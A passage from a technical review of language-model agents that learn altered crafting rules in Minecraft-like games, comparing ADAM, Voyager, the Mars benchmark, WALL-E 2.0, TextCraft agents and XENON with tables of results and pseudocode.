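Outdated messages would have supported Voyager's outdated prior knowledge, as in the stone pickaxe example. The test therefore measured how Voyager copes with wrong beliefs and possibly false messages together, which makes the result much harder to interpret.

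ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT give a rough idea of how much wrong beliefs slow an agent that doesn't get such messages. They used the same language model as Voyager but had ADAM's prepared actions, and they probably didn't receive Voyager's feedback. Altering the recipes added between 16 and 40 steps to making their first wooden tool, compared with 87 for Voyager and 101 for Voyager Guided. The comparison is loose because these agents were already slow with the original recipes, so they had less of an advantage to lose. Still, it suggests that something besides GPT-4 Turbo's memory of the recipes held Voyager back.

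Two more runs of Voyager with altered recipes could separate the two causes, but Yu and Lu did neither. In one run, the messages would match the new rules, which would show how well Voyager follows correct advice that contradicts its prior knowledge. In the other, the messages would report only that crafting failed, which would show whether Voyager can find a recipe by itself.

It is also unclear how either agent carried out the new recipes. Most of the crafting scripts in YuShu's code place a crafting table and then call `craftItem`, the function that Voyager uses. If that function looks up recipes in an outdated table, it can't make a pickaxe from coal for either agent. The team must have changed the recipe table, the function or the scripts for the test.

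One published script shows how the recipes could have been altered. To make a crafting table, the script checks for four planks, throws them away and issues a command that puts a crafting table in the inventory. A script like this can impose any recipe without changing the game. If ADAM's scripts contained the new recipes but Voyager's functions did not, the two agents followed different rules. Voyager made wooden and stone tools in most runs, so its functions must have worked for at least some of the recipes.

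### The same language model, with better evidence

A separate experiment indicates that GPT-4 Turbo was probably able to accept a new recipe. Yu and Lu tried several language models in ADAM's guessing step, with both ordinary and altered recipes, and counted how often ADAM arrived at the correct causes after its interventions. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2, an older open-weight model, on 754 questions and answers about ordinary Minecraft recipes.

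| Language model | Ordinary recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-4 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 of 35 | 32 of 35 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 23 of 35 | 16 of 35 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, fine-tuned | 27 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, fine-tuned | 5 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

The GPT models knew ordinary recipes far better than the untuned Llama models, so they had the most to unlearn. GPT-4 Turbo still succeeded in every case after the recipes changed, and its guesses included a wrong or unnecessary item in only about one case in ten. It was given records of what an action used up and produced, and it followed them. The same model failed to reach iron tools in Voyager, where it had to infer the rules from failed programs and crafting messages. The information an agent gives its language model evidently matters a great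 deal when the rules are unfamiliar.

Fine-tuning helped the larger Llama model only with the recipes it was trained on. The fine-tuned model succeeded in four more cases than the untuned model with ordinary recipes and in one fewer with altered recipes, though a difference of one is too small to show that memorising recipes did lasting harm. The smaller Llama model did badly even with the recipes it was trained on, which supports Yu and Lu's conclusion that reasoning matters more than recall in this step.

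ADAM's interventions remove unnecessary causes but never add missing ones, so a model that keeps omitting a required item will fail the first check each time. According to Yu and Lu, omissions are most common in smelting, which requires raw metal, fuel and a furnace together.

### Rules in ADAM's scripts

ADAM learns its dependency graph by experiment, but people wrote the actions it experiments with. An agent with a `craftStonePickaxe` action doesn't have to discover that stone pickaxes exist or that cobblestone is worth trying in a crafting grid. Voyager has to write its own program for each task, so it has more freedom but can also fail in more ways.

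Some scripts also enforce rules themselves. In YuShu's code, the script for iron ore stops if the agent has no stone pickaxe, and the scripts for gold and diamond ore stop if it has no iron pickaxe. When ADAM removes the stone pickaxe and gets no iron, it learns what the script requires. That requirement matches Minecraft's rule for iron, but the coal script requires a wooden pickaxe even though a stone one can mine coal in the game. An experimenter who changed which pickaxe works on iron would have to rewrite the script before ADAM could discover the change.

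The same applies to the list that determines which items unlock which actions. It reveals part of the order of the technology tree, though it contains no recipes. It could also leave ADAM stuck after a recipe change, because the published code repeats an action until it yields something, with no limit on attempts. If cobblestone unlocked the stone pickaxe before the agent had ever seen coal, ADAM could keep trying to craft a pickaxe it couldn't make.

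ADAM also has an advantage over Voyager because it starts each experiment with items it has seen before, so it doesn't have to chop wood again to test a pickaxe. Voyager has to gather its materials in the world, and when a program fails, it may have to replace what it used. ADAM does start its final tasks with an empty inventory, so the two are more comparable at that stage.

Yu and Lu emphasise that ADAM sees the game as a person does. A second model, LLaVA, describes screenshots in words for GPT-4 Turbo, which receives neither coordinates nor the names of nearby blocks. ADAM found a river in two of three runs. Voyager also found one in two runs with its usual block data, but in none without it. However, ADAM's collecting scripts, like Voyager's, use Mineflayer to locate blocks up to 32 blocks away, so they can find ore using information hidden from a human player.

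### Recipes that change after ADAM has learned them

The recipes in this test differed from those in the ordinary game but stayed the same throughout each run. ADAM would probably have trouble with a recipe that changed during a run. In the published code, ADAM experiments only with actions missing from its graph, so once it has learned that a stone pickaxe requires sticks, it never tests that edge again. If the recipe later required coal instead, the planner would still receive the old edge. The prompt also includes the three most recent actions and their results, so GPT-4 Turbo might detect the failures, but its response would not correct the graph.

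In principle, ADAM could fix this by discarding the edges for an action that had failed several times and repeating its experiments. Deciding when a failure justifies doing so is harder, since mining scripts also fail when there is no ore nearby.

Experiments of this kind also depend on restarting the game with chosen items, which is rarely possible in ordinary play. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of team competitions in Minecraft and an agent system called TactiCrafter. TactiCrafter instead learns dependencies by updating a causal graph after each two-minute match from a record of the events. It can use whatever happened during the match, but a match may not include the comparison needed to tell whether an item was necessary.

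Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents in Open-ended Worlds*, question the assumption that an agent's world follows a single, unchanging causal rule. They argue that because an agent sees only a small part of its world, the rules it observes can shift as it enters new situations, even if the underlying world stays the same. If a script for collecting iron ore fails in one region, the rule there may be different, or the region may just have no iron. ADAM's graph cannot record that a dependency holds only in some circumstances.

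## Mars: survival worlds that contradict common sense

Yu and Lu changed recipes but left most of Minecraft alone, so cows were still harmless and lava was still deadly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) went further in *Mars*, altering the survival game Crafter so that mining stone can yield a diamond, cows can shoot arrows and lava can be good to drink. They also published the complete rules of each world they tested, so readers can often work out why an agent failed.

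Agents built on GPT-4 performed fairly well when only the terrain changed. They did much worse when blocks yielded unexpected materials, and in one such world an agent with a skill library did worse than a simpler agent without one. Writing down the new world's rules helped somewhat. A later agent, WALL-E 2.0, turns such rules into code that checks each action before the agent takes it.

### Crafter

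*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a game designed to keep many of Minecraft's challenges but run fast enough that experiments need little computing. The player moves around a grid of 64 × 64 squares and sees only the nearest 9 × 7. Every episode has a new map of grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, and loses health after neglecting any of these for too long. Zombies roam the grassland, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

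Crafter has 17 actions. One interacts with whatever is in front of the player, so it can mine a block, attack a creature or drink from a lake. Others place an object or make a tool. If the player lacks the materials for a tool, the action has no effect. Voyager's crafting function lists the missing ingredients, but an agent in Crafter sees only that its inventory hasn't changed.

The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting coal, placing a table, defeating a zombie and waking up after sleeping. Its technology tree is a shorter version of Minecraft's, from wood to stone to iron to diamond. An agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point it regains and minus 0.1 for each one it loses. The total reward is therefore close to the number of achievements unlocked.

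Hafner also defines a score that gives more weight to rare achievements:

```
S = exp( (1/22) × sum of ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1
```

Here s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Suppose one agent unlocks the same 11 achievements in every episode and no others, while another unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half of its episodes. Both average 11 achievements per episode, but the first agent scores 9% and the second 50%. Human experts scored 50.5% in ordinary Crafter, with an average reward of 14.3.

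### What Mars changes

Mars alters three parts of the game, including terrain and survival. Terrain changes affect where materials lie and what happens when the player walks on them. For example, coal might appear in grassland, or sand might restore health. Survival changes affect how creatures behave and what food and drink do. In one world, cows shoot arrows and are inedible, but zombies are good to eat.

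Changes to task dependencies affect the affordances and recipes. A block may yield a different material or require a different tool, and a table or furnace may take different materials. The ingredients of tools stay the same, so a wooden pickaxe still takes one wood, but some tools require a furnace nearby as well as a table. The world in which only task dependencies change compares with ordinary Crafter as follows:

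| Action | Ordinary Crafter | Altered world |
|---|---|---|
| Mine a tree | wood, by hand | stone, with an iron pickaxe |
| Mine grass | sometimes a sapling, by hand | wood, by hand |
| Mine stone | stone, with a wooden pickaxe | diamond, by hand |
| Mine coal | coal, with a wooden pickaxe | iron, with a wooden pickaxe |
| Mine iron | iron, with a stone pickaxe | sometimes a sapling, with a stone pickaxe |
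| Mine diamond | diamond, with an iron pickaxe | coal, by hand |
| Place a table | 2 wood | 2 diamonds |
| Place a furnace | 4 stone | 4 iron |

A player who knows these rules can get through the technology tree without much trouble. Two blocks of stone yield the diamonds for a table, so diamond, the hardest material to get in ordinary Crafter, is one of the easiest here. Grass yields the wood for a wooden pickaxe. The player uses that pickaxe to get iron from coal blocks, and then coal from a diamond block. Wood, coal and iron make an iron pickaxe, which can cut down trees for stone. The stone pickaxe comes after the iron one because it requires stone and a furnace.

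Another world changes terrain, survival and task dependencies together. An agent there needs a sapling to drink from a lake, and it needs a wooden pickaxe to collect the sapling. Making the pickaxe requires a table and a furnace. Lava quenches thirst from the start and also relieves hunger. An agent that avoids lava, as it should in ordinary Crafter, could die of thirst before it is able to drink from a lake.

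*RoleWorld* (2026), which tests a newer agent in the same worlds, points out that changes like these make an object's name an unreliable guide to what it does. Within each world, however, the altered rules stay fixed. Although the map is new in every episode, stone that yields a diamond in the first episode still yields one in the fifth. Some outcomes are random (in one world, a tree can yield either wood or a diamond), but the odds stay the same.

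### Keeping an altered world playable

Random changes can easily make a game impossible. If collecting wood required a wooden pickaxe, for instance, nobody could make the first pickaxe. Tang and colleagues therefore use a program that works backward from each achievement through everything it requires, including alternative ways to get the same item. They accept a world only if every achievement can be traced back to something the player can do at the start.

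Mars also checks the map. If the player needs stone before mining diamonds, but diamonds surround all the stone, the player is stuck even though the technology tree is valid. Another program simulates a player unlocking every achievement, to confirm that there is enough of each material. It has to count materials that appear during play, because mining a block can leave a different one behind.

Other restrictions keep the worlds from becoming arbitrary. Mars adds no new objects, every item is obtainable, and every tool has a use. If something lowers the player's health, food or drink, something else must raise it. For example, in a world where cows hurt the player, eating a zombie might restore health.

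The team also had skilled Crafter players try the seven altered worlds. After five episodes of practice, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18. The worlds are therefore learnable, at least for people who already know the ordinary game.

### Four GPT-4 agents

Tang and colleagues tested ordinary Crafter and seven altered worlds. Three of the altered worlds change one part of the game, three change two, and one changes all three parts. GPT-4 received a text description of the visible squares, with names and coordinates, along with the agent's condition and inventory.

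Two of the agents, ReAct and Reflexion, are versions of those in the Voyager comparison. They choose one action at a time and remember only a short stretch of recent play. The third has a skill library based on Voyager and on JARVIS-1, another Minecraft agent that reuses successful plans. GPT-4 proposes a task, divides it into sub-goals such as "mine one tree", and chooses individual actions to carry them out. If the task succeeds, the agent saves the list of sub-goals in its library, whereas Voyager saves programs.

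The fourth agent adds a method called Induction from Reflection (IfR), in which GPT-4 writes down rules as it plays. The agents with a skill library had five episodes to learn in each world. All four agents had nine test trials per world, and their prompts described the game as "counter-commonsense", with some mechanics different from Minecraft's. The agents were therefore told that their prior knowledge might be wrong and had to find out only where.

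Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the score:

| What changes | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill library | IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 / 8.0% | 6.0 / 5.3% | 8.0 / 8.3% | 9.0 / 13.0% |
| Terrain | 7.4 / 7.6% | 6.4 / 7.4% | 9.5 / 11.9% | 8.0 / 11.8% |
| Survival | 6.4 / 8.0% | 4.6 / 5.5% | 7.9 / 9.7% | 7.7 / 11.0% |
| Task dependencies | 5.0 / 4.6% | 3.2 / 2.2% | 1.5 / 1.5% | 5.6 / 6.9% |
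| Terrain and survival | 6.7 / 7.1% | 4.9 / 4.7% | 3.0 / 2.8% | 6.8 / 6.7% |
| Terrain and tasks | 4.8 / 3.8% | 5.3 / 5.5% | 5.5 / 4.1% | 6.9 / 7.1% |
| Survival and tasks | 1.5 / 1.3% | 1.0 / 1.1% | 2.3 / 1.9% | 3.3 / 2.1% |
| All three | 0.7 / 1.0% | −0.4 / 0.2% | −0.5 / 0.2% | 0.1 / 0.6% |

Changing only the terrain did little harm. In that world, materials work as usual but appear in different places. Coal is in grassland and iron is in sand, where they may be easier to reach than in the mountains.

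Changes to task dependencies were much harder, especially for the skill library. Its reward fell from 8.0 to 1.5, while ReAct's fell only from 7.7 to 5.0. The resulting gap between the agents is large compared with the variation between trials. The library also did badly when terrain and survival changed together, although either change alone had little effect. The combined world is more severe than the terrain world because grass blocks the player's way and stepping on coal is fatal.

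No agent achieved much in the world with all three changes. The health an agent loses in dying lowers its reward by up to 0.9, so a reward of 0.1 can mean that the agent unlocked one achievement and died.

### Reinforcement learning in familiar and unfamiliar worlds

Poor results could mean that an altered world is harder even for an agent that knows its rules. Tang and colleagues provide a useful comparison with DreamerV3, the reinforcement-learning agent that found diamonds in Minecraft. They trained it separately in each world for a million steps and ran twenty trials. In an appendix, they also took the version trained in ordinary Crafter and tested it in the altered worlds. The average rewards were:

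| What changes | Trained in that world | Trained in ordinary Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Task dependencies | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Survival and tasks | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 |

In the world with altered survival rules and task dependencies, DreamerV3 scored 9.6 after training there but only 2.2 after training in the ordinary game. That world is clearly playable, and most of the drop comes from unfamiliar rules. The world with all three changes seems harder in itself, since DreamerV3 scored only 5.1 there even after a million training steps.

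Without retraining, DreamerV3 did worse than ReAct in most of the altered worlds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DreamerV3 had to interpret images, while ReAct could read the name of every nearby object. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the team also trained in each world, never averaged more than 2.1.

### Plans that succeeded by accident

The skill library's failures show how an agent can save a plan that doesn't work. In the world with altered task dependencies, wood comes from grass, but the library's published plans for collecting wood all tell the agent to mine a tree. Tang and colleagues infer that GPT-4 planned to mine a tree and then happened to mine grass while carrying out the plan. The agent ended up with wood, so the task counted as a success:

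```
plan:     mine tree
action:   mine grass
result:   1 wood
stored:   "to collect wood, mine tree"
```

The library stored GPT-4's plan instead of the actions the agent had taken. The next time the agent needed wood, it retrieved a plan that appeared to have worked and went looking for a tree. In this world, trees yield stone and require an iron pickaxe.

Voyager would be less likely to make this mistake, because it stores the code that actually ran. A program that mined a tree would have produced no wood here, so self-verification should have rejected it. The Mars results are therefore evidence against storing loosely executed plans, and weaker evidence against storing programs. Tang and colleagues think the skill library probably also did poorly because, unlike ReAct, it planned several steps ahead.

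### Writing down the rules

Induction from Reflection adds a second store, a library of rules. Whenever the agent finishes a sub-goal, fails at it or runs out of time, GPT-4 infers a possible rule from the recent actions and observations and writes it in ordinary language, such as "standing on the iron can increase the player's health". GPT-4 then uses the library when it proposes tasks, plans sub-goals and chooses actions.

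The agent can therefore learn from a failed sub-goal, whereas the skill library keeps only successes. IfR scored 5.6 with altered task dependencies, against 1.5 for the skill library, and 6.8 with altered terrain and survival, against 3.0. Its lead over ReAct was smaller, averaging 5.5 to 4.6 across the altered worlds, even though IfR had five episodes of practice that ReAct did not. When the team replaced GPT-4 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, IfR outscored ReAct in all eight worlds, though often only slightly.

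Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the library's rules with the real rules. After five episodes, at most 68% of the library's rules were correct, and they covered no more than 28% of the real rules. The agent was best at learning about terrain and worst at learning task dependencies.

Prior knowledge caused some of the gaps by limiting what the agent tried. In GPT-4's prior knowledge, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, so an agent without one didn't try to mine them. It couldn't discover that a diamond block in that world yields coal and requires no tool.

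Prior knowledge also led the agent to misread evidence. In one case, it mined a diamond block by accident and received coal, but it recorded the rule "Interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond." ADAM's records of what each action used up and produced would have made that mistake harder to miss. In another case, an agent with a drink level of 1 out of 9 kept trying to drink from a lake. In its reflections, it noted that nothing had changed and that further attempts might not help, but it never suggested that it might need another item. It needed a sapling, which is hard to guess.

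The prompt may have contributed. One of its worked examples of how to infer a rule ends with the conclusion that "The stone block cannot be mined by hand," which is true in ordinary Crafter but false in all four worlds with altered task dependencies. GPT-4 could have taken this as a fact about the game. The team's own explanation is that the examples were too unlike the new rules to help much.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

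A correct rule doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In one trial, GPT-4 recognised that placing a table takes two diamonds, but its revised plan was to mine grass for more wood and then place the table.

Tang and colleagues measured this problem separately by giving ReAct the full rules in its prompt. In the world where survival and task dependencies were altered, this raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9, so not knowing the rules was a large part of the difficulty. But ReAct earned 7.9 in ordinary Crafter with a similar list of rules, so it probably also had trouble applying rules that contradict common sense. Some of that gap could come from the altered world being harder.

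Mars also tests ReAct with Crafter's ordinary rules added to its prompt, even though they are wrong for the modified worlds and the prompt warns that the game is different. GPT-4 already knew Crafter well, answering 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions correctly, and adding the rules made little difference in most worlds. With altered task dependencies, however, ReAct's reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8. This supports the suspicion that outdated crafting messages held Voyager back in Yu and Lu's experiment.

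### WALL-E 2.0: rules that check an action

IfR depends on GPT-4 to read and follow its rules. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns the rules into Python functions that run before the agent acts. The agent also has a world model, another call to GPT-4 that predicts only whether an action will succeed or fail.

```
repeat:
    GPT-4 proposes an action
    the world model predicts success or failure
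    the code rules correct the prediction if they disagree
    if the prediction is failure and retries remain:
        return the reason and a suggestion; propose again
    otherwise: carry out the action and record the result
```

Learning the rules takes four steps. The system first compares the world model's predictions with what happened and collects the wrong predictions. GPT-4 then extracts three forms of knowledge from the agent's experience. Action rules describe when an action fails. A knowledge graph records requirements, such as how many units of one item are needed for another. A scene graph records where the agent has seen things, so the agent can remember a lake after walking away.

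In the third step, GPT-4 translates this knowledge into code. Each function receives the agent's situation and proposed action, and returns a verdict, an explanation and a suggestion. One published function, in outline, is:

```
if the action is "make a tool" and no table is nearby:
    verdict:     failure
    suggestion:  move closer to a table
```

The last step removes rules that don't help. A rule is useful if it corrects a wrong prediction, so the system first picks the rule that corrects the most. It then picks the rule that corrects the most of those remaining, and continues until no rule adds anything. Suppose the world model has made four mistakes:

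```
rule A corrects mistakes 1, 2 and 3    keep
rule B corrects mistakes 3 and 4       keep, because of 4
rule C corrects mistakes 2 and 3       discard
```

The system also discards any rule that predicts the wrong result for an action. Otherwise, a false rule could keep blocking an action that works.

### Where the code rules helped

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, five learning episodes and nine trials, as in the original experiment. They compared WALL-E 2.0 with the published results for IfR. Each cell again gives reward and score:

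| What changes | IfR | WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 / 13.0% | 9.5 / 20.3% |
| Terrain | 8.0 / 11.8% | 10.7 / 27.8% |
| Survival | 7.7 / 11.0% | 13.8 / 50.8% |
| Task dependencies | 5.6 / 6.9% | 6.4 / 9.3% |
| Terrain and survival | 6.8 / 6.7% | 5.5 / 8.6% |
| Terrain and tasks | 6.9 / 7.1% | 5.8 / 4.7% |
| Survival and tasks | 3.3 / 2.1% | 3.2 / 3.3% |
| All three | 0.1 / 0.6% | 1.3 / 2.2% |

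Across the seven altered worlds, WALL-E 2.0 raised the average reward from 5.5 to 6.7 and the average score from 6.6% to 15.2%. More than 90% of the score gain came from the two worlds that change only terrain or only survival. In the four worlds with altered task dependencies, WALL-E 2.0 earned an average reward of 4.2, compared with 4.0 for IfR. The code rules offered little or no advantage for the kind of change that Yu and Lu made in Minecraft.

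Oddly, WALL-E 2.0 did better in the survival world than in ordinary Crafter. According to the published rules, only cows hurt the player there. Zombies still approach, but eating them restores health. Once an agent has learned to deal with cows, this world may be safer than the original. Zhou and colleagues report that results varied a lot with the number of cows near the starting point.

Task dependencies remained difficult for at least two reasons. The world model predicts only whether an action will succeed, on the assumption that the rest follows from that. If crafting a table succeeds, for example, the agent has a table and less wood. But in a world where stone yields diamonds, the agent can know that mining stone will succeed without knowing what it will get. The knowledge graph can record the diamond, but the action rules can't, because their prompt covers only the conditions under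 which an action fails.

The other reason is chance, because three of the four worlds with altered task dependencies include blocks that can yield either of two materials. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent random outcomes and usually treats them as failures. They also suggest that their rules are too simple for worlds where several parts of the game change at once.

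*One Life to Learn* (2025) tests for such gaps more directly. Its system learns Crafter's rules as code, each with a precondition and an effect. The tests include more than 40 short scenarios, many of them in pairs. In one scenario the player mines stone with the required pickaxe, and in its partner the player tries without it. A correct set of rules has to predict both results, including that nothing happens in the second. A game score can't show whether an agent can predict both, since the agent may know a rule and never need it.

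### Prior knowledge inside the code

Turning a rule into code ensures that the agent can't overlook it, but not that the rule is right. One published WALL-E 2.0 rule is that placing something requires the necessary materials. GPT-4 translated this into a function that checks whether the object itself is in the inventory. But in Crafter, players never carry tables, because placing one turns the materials directly into a table on the ground. As written, the function would reject every attempt to place a table.

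The system should discard such a rule once it has wrongly predicted a failure. But the agent must first place a table despite the warning, which can happen only if it keeps proposing the action until its retries run out. A false rule that blocks an action therefore also keeps the agent from seeing evidence that the rule is wrong. In the world with altered task dependencies, a rule that stone requires a pickaxe could keep the agent from ever discovering how easy diamonds are to get.

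Some functions also query a language model while they run. The published check for crafting a tool uses the model to find which materials the tool requires, and the check for mining stone uses it to judge whether a given tool is better than a wooden pickaxe. The model answers from prior knowledge, which is safe for crafting in Mars because Mars never changes the ingredients of tools. But if someone changed those ingredients, as in ADAM's test, the function could hold the agent to the old recipe more strictly than a sentence in a prompt would.

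### Removing parts of WALL-E 2.0

Zhou and colleagues removed or moved parts of the system and compared average results in Mars.

| Version | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent alone | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| With a world model but no learned knowledge | 3.8 | 4.1% |
| With learned knowledge in the agent's prompt | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| With learned knowledge in the world model (full system) | 6.7 | 15.3% |
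| With learned knowledge in both | 6.3 | 13.1% |
| Action rules only | 5.1 | 8.3% |
| Graphs only | 4.4 | 5.2% |
| Full system without removing rules | 1.5 | 1.6% |

Asking GPT-4 to predict the results of its own actions was almost useless without learned knowledge, probably because it proposed the actions and predicted their results using the same incorrect assumptions. Putting the learned knowledge in the agent's prompt helped, and using it to check actions helped more.

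Removing bad rules mattered most. When the agent kept every rule, it earned a reward of 1.5, less than half of what it earned with no rules. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noisy and conflicting rules. Keeping only the most useful rule raised the reward to 4.3, and the full system used only six rules.

Over five episodes, the share of the world model's original mistakes that the learned rules corrected rose from zero to 92.3%, while the agent's reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Adding a skill library to the same basic agent raised its reward only to 4.5. The 92.3% covers only mistakes about whether an action would succeed, so the agent may still know little about what its actions produce.

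### Failure rules in TextCraft

*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two memories. The first stores successful attempts divided into stages, which a language model uses to outline a new task. The second stores Python functions, derived from failed actions, that check proposed actions. If a function rejects one, the model can revise the action up to five times.

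The team is stricter than Zhou and colleagues about false alarms. They test each candidate function on all the recorded actions and discard it if it would have blocked any that worked. From the rest, they pick those that catch the most failures. This keeps the agent from adopting rules that contradict its experience, but it can still adopt wrong rules about actions it has never tried.

One test used TextCraft, a text game with Minecraft-style recipes in which the agent has to make intermediate items before the final one. From 497 successful and 219 failed actions, the system produced seven candidate functions and kept three, which check, for instance, whether the agent has enough of each ingredient. The agent completed 94 of 100 tasks, compared with 88 for ExpeL, which records lessons from past attempts in ordinary language, and 66 for WALL-E 2.0. All three used GPT-4o.

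A smaller experiment with household tasks compared ways of applying the rules. With the same plan memory throughout, the agent completed 44 of 50 tasks without rules, 42 with rules in its prompt and 47 with executable checks. The differences are small for 50 tasks, but they are in the same direction as the results for WALL-E 2.0.

Every TextCraft task description lists the recipes the task needs, so TextCraft doesn't test whether an agent can discover them. The checks read the ingredients from that list, which lets the same function work for a recipe the agent has never used. In Mars, the agent would first have to work out the recipes itself.

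## XENON: correcting wrong beliefs from success and failure

An agent that has to work out recipes itself may learn very little from a failure. Suppose it tries to craft a stone pickaxe from cobblestone and sticks and learns only that it has no pickaxe. It may have the wrong ingredients or too few of them. Crafting may be the wrong way to get the item, or the controller (the script or trained model that carries out the agent's actions) may have gotten stuck. Voyager's error messages and ADAM's inventory records help narrow down the cause. Lee and colleagues built XENON for the harder case, in which the feedback on each step of a plan is only success or failure.

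XENON keeps a dependency graph and a count of how often each action has worked for each item. Fixed procedures correct both, so the agent doesn't rely on its language model to detect its own mistakes. In a text-only version of Minecraft with altered rules, XENON learned the exact requirements of about 97% of 67 items. In the full game, where the rules were ordinary but the controller often failed to gather materials, it learned about 60%.

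### DECKARD's guesses

XENON builds on DECKARD, an earlier agent that Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (2023). Before training, OpenAI's Codex model guessed what each of 391 Minecraft items requires. It got the ingredients and quantities exactly right for 55% of them, and for 69% of the 37 items that lead to tools.

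DECKARD alternates between a "Dream" phase and a "Wake" phase. In the Dream phase, it uses the guesses to pick an item it seems able to get using what it has already obtained. If it has a goal, it considers only items on the guessed route to that goal. In the Wake phase, it gathers the guessed requirements and explores until it gets the item or runs out of time. The first time it obtains an item, it records how.

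With the guesses, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million training steps. Without them, it took 32 million, because it also learned to collect many items that a pickaxe doesn't need.

However, a wrong guess can persist through many failures. After a set number of failed attempts, DECKARD stops favouring the items its guesses point to and explores from everything it has obtained so far. It may then find the right recipe by chance. For example, Codex guessed that players can collect glass without tools or crafting. DECKARD eventually made glass and recorded the correct recipe, but its earlier failures had only widened the search without changing the guess.

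Nottingham and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses by taking a correct graph and either deleting requirements or adding sand as an extra ingredient. Even with many errors, DECKARD still learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than the version without guesses. But unneeded sand is a fairly mild error, because the agent can collect it and having some in the inventory doesn't stop a recipe from working. An ingredient that doesn't exist would block the item until the agent gave up on the guess.

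### Deciding whether the action was wrong

XENON's language model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It starts with three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond, and guesses the requirements of the other items. These guesses are much worse than Codex's. Qwen named the right ingredients for 23% of items and the right ingredients and quantities for 8%.

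For each item on the way to its goal, XENON chooses one of three actions: mine, craft or smelt. For every item v and action a, it counts the successes, S(a, v), and the failures, F(a, v). Two formulas sort the actions:

```
invalid:  F(a, v) ≥ S(a, v) + x0
valid:    S(a, v) > 0  and  S(a, v) > F(a, v) − x0
```

The threshold x0 is 2 by default, so an action that has never worked becomes invalid after two failures, and one that has worked five times becomes invalid after seven. The threshold allows for a controller that sometimes fails even when the action is right.

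If an item has a valid action, XENON reuses it without calling the language model. Otherwise the model chooses from the actions that are not yet invalid, using examples of what worked for similar items. In an example from Lee and colleagues' conference slides, mining has failed twice for an item, crafting has failed once, and smelting has not failed. XENON removes mining from the prompt, and the model picks crafting. The prompt doesn't include the history of failures, because language models often make poor use of long prompts.

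When all three actions are invalid, XENON treats the item's requirements in the graph as wrong. It revises them and resets the item's counts to zero, since an action that failed with the wrong ingredients may work with the right ones. This revision can be a mistake if the controller is unreliable. Six failures in deep water are counted the same way as six failures with the wrong recipe, so XENON would discard correct requirements.

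### Borrowing requirements from similar items

To revise an item's requirements, XENON finds the three items with the most similar names among those it has already obtained. It combines everything those three required into a new list, with one of each tool and several units of each material, increasing by two with every revision. The recipe fails if the list has too little material, but requesting too much at once can overwhelm the controller.

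An iron nugget is a good example. Players craft nuggets from an iron ingot, but Qwen guessed that they take one iron ore and a crafting table. If the agent has those two things and no ingots, the correction would go like this:

```
guess:            1 iron ore, 1 crafting table
mine:             fails twice -> invalid
craft:            fails twice -> invalid
smelt:            fails twice -> invalid

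similar items:    iron ingot, iron pickaxe, iron shovel
new list:         iron ore, coal, sticks, iron ingots,
                  furnace, crafting table

craft:            succeeds; 1 iron ingot is gone
learned:          1 iron ingot -> iron nugget
```

After the revision, the agent may waste up to four more attempts on mining and smelting before it tries crafting again.

Most of the new list is wrong, but this does no harm because the `craft` action takes only the name of the desired item, and the game uses up whatever the recipe requires. XENON then compares the inventory before and after, as ADAM does, and replaces the list with the items that disappeared. The list therefore only needs to include enough of each required ingredient. It would help a human player much less, because a human has to place the correct items in the crafting grid.

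For mined items, XENON records the best pickaxe the agent is carrying as the requirement. This assumes that pickaxes are the only tools that matter for mining, and it can overstate what an item needs. If the agent already had an iron pickaxe when it first mined coal, XENON would record that coal requires one.

XENON still cannot obtain some items after several revisions, perhaps because the language model made them up. Once XENON has revised an item more than three times, it treats the item as possibly nonexistent and also revises every item that depends on it. In case the item does exist, XENON changes the item's requirements to eight units of every material XENON has ever used in a recipe. This resembles ADAM's method of experimenting with a full inventory, except that XENON has to gather everything itself.

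### Altered recipes and altered actions

Lee and colleagues tested XENON with altered rules in MC-TextWorld, a text-only simulator of Minecraft. An action there succeeds immediately if it is the right one and the agent has what it requires, so failures always mean that something in the agent's knowledge is wrong. The 67 goal items range from sticks to diamond armour. The team measured accuracy as the share of these items whose requirements in the learned graph were exactly right:

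```
accuracy = items with exactly correct requirements / 67
```

A recipe with the right ingredients but the wrong quantity counts as an error.

The team altered the rules in two ways. They replaced one of an item's required items with another chosen at random from a pool. They also changed the action that produces an item from crafting to mining or smelting, so an agent might have to smelt something it would normally make at a crafting table. Both kinds of change had three levels of intensity, each keeping the changes from the level below and adding more. With its initial knowledge, the agent could obtain 16 of the goal items under ordinary rules, 14 at level 1, 11 at level 2 and 9 at level 3, where seven items had altered rules.

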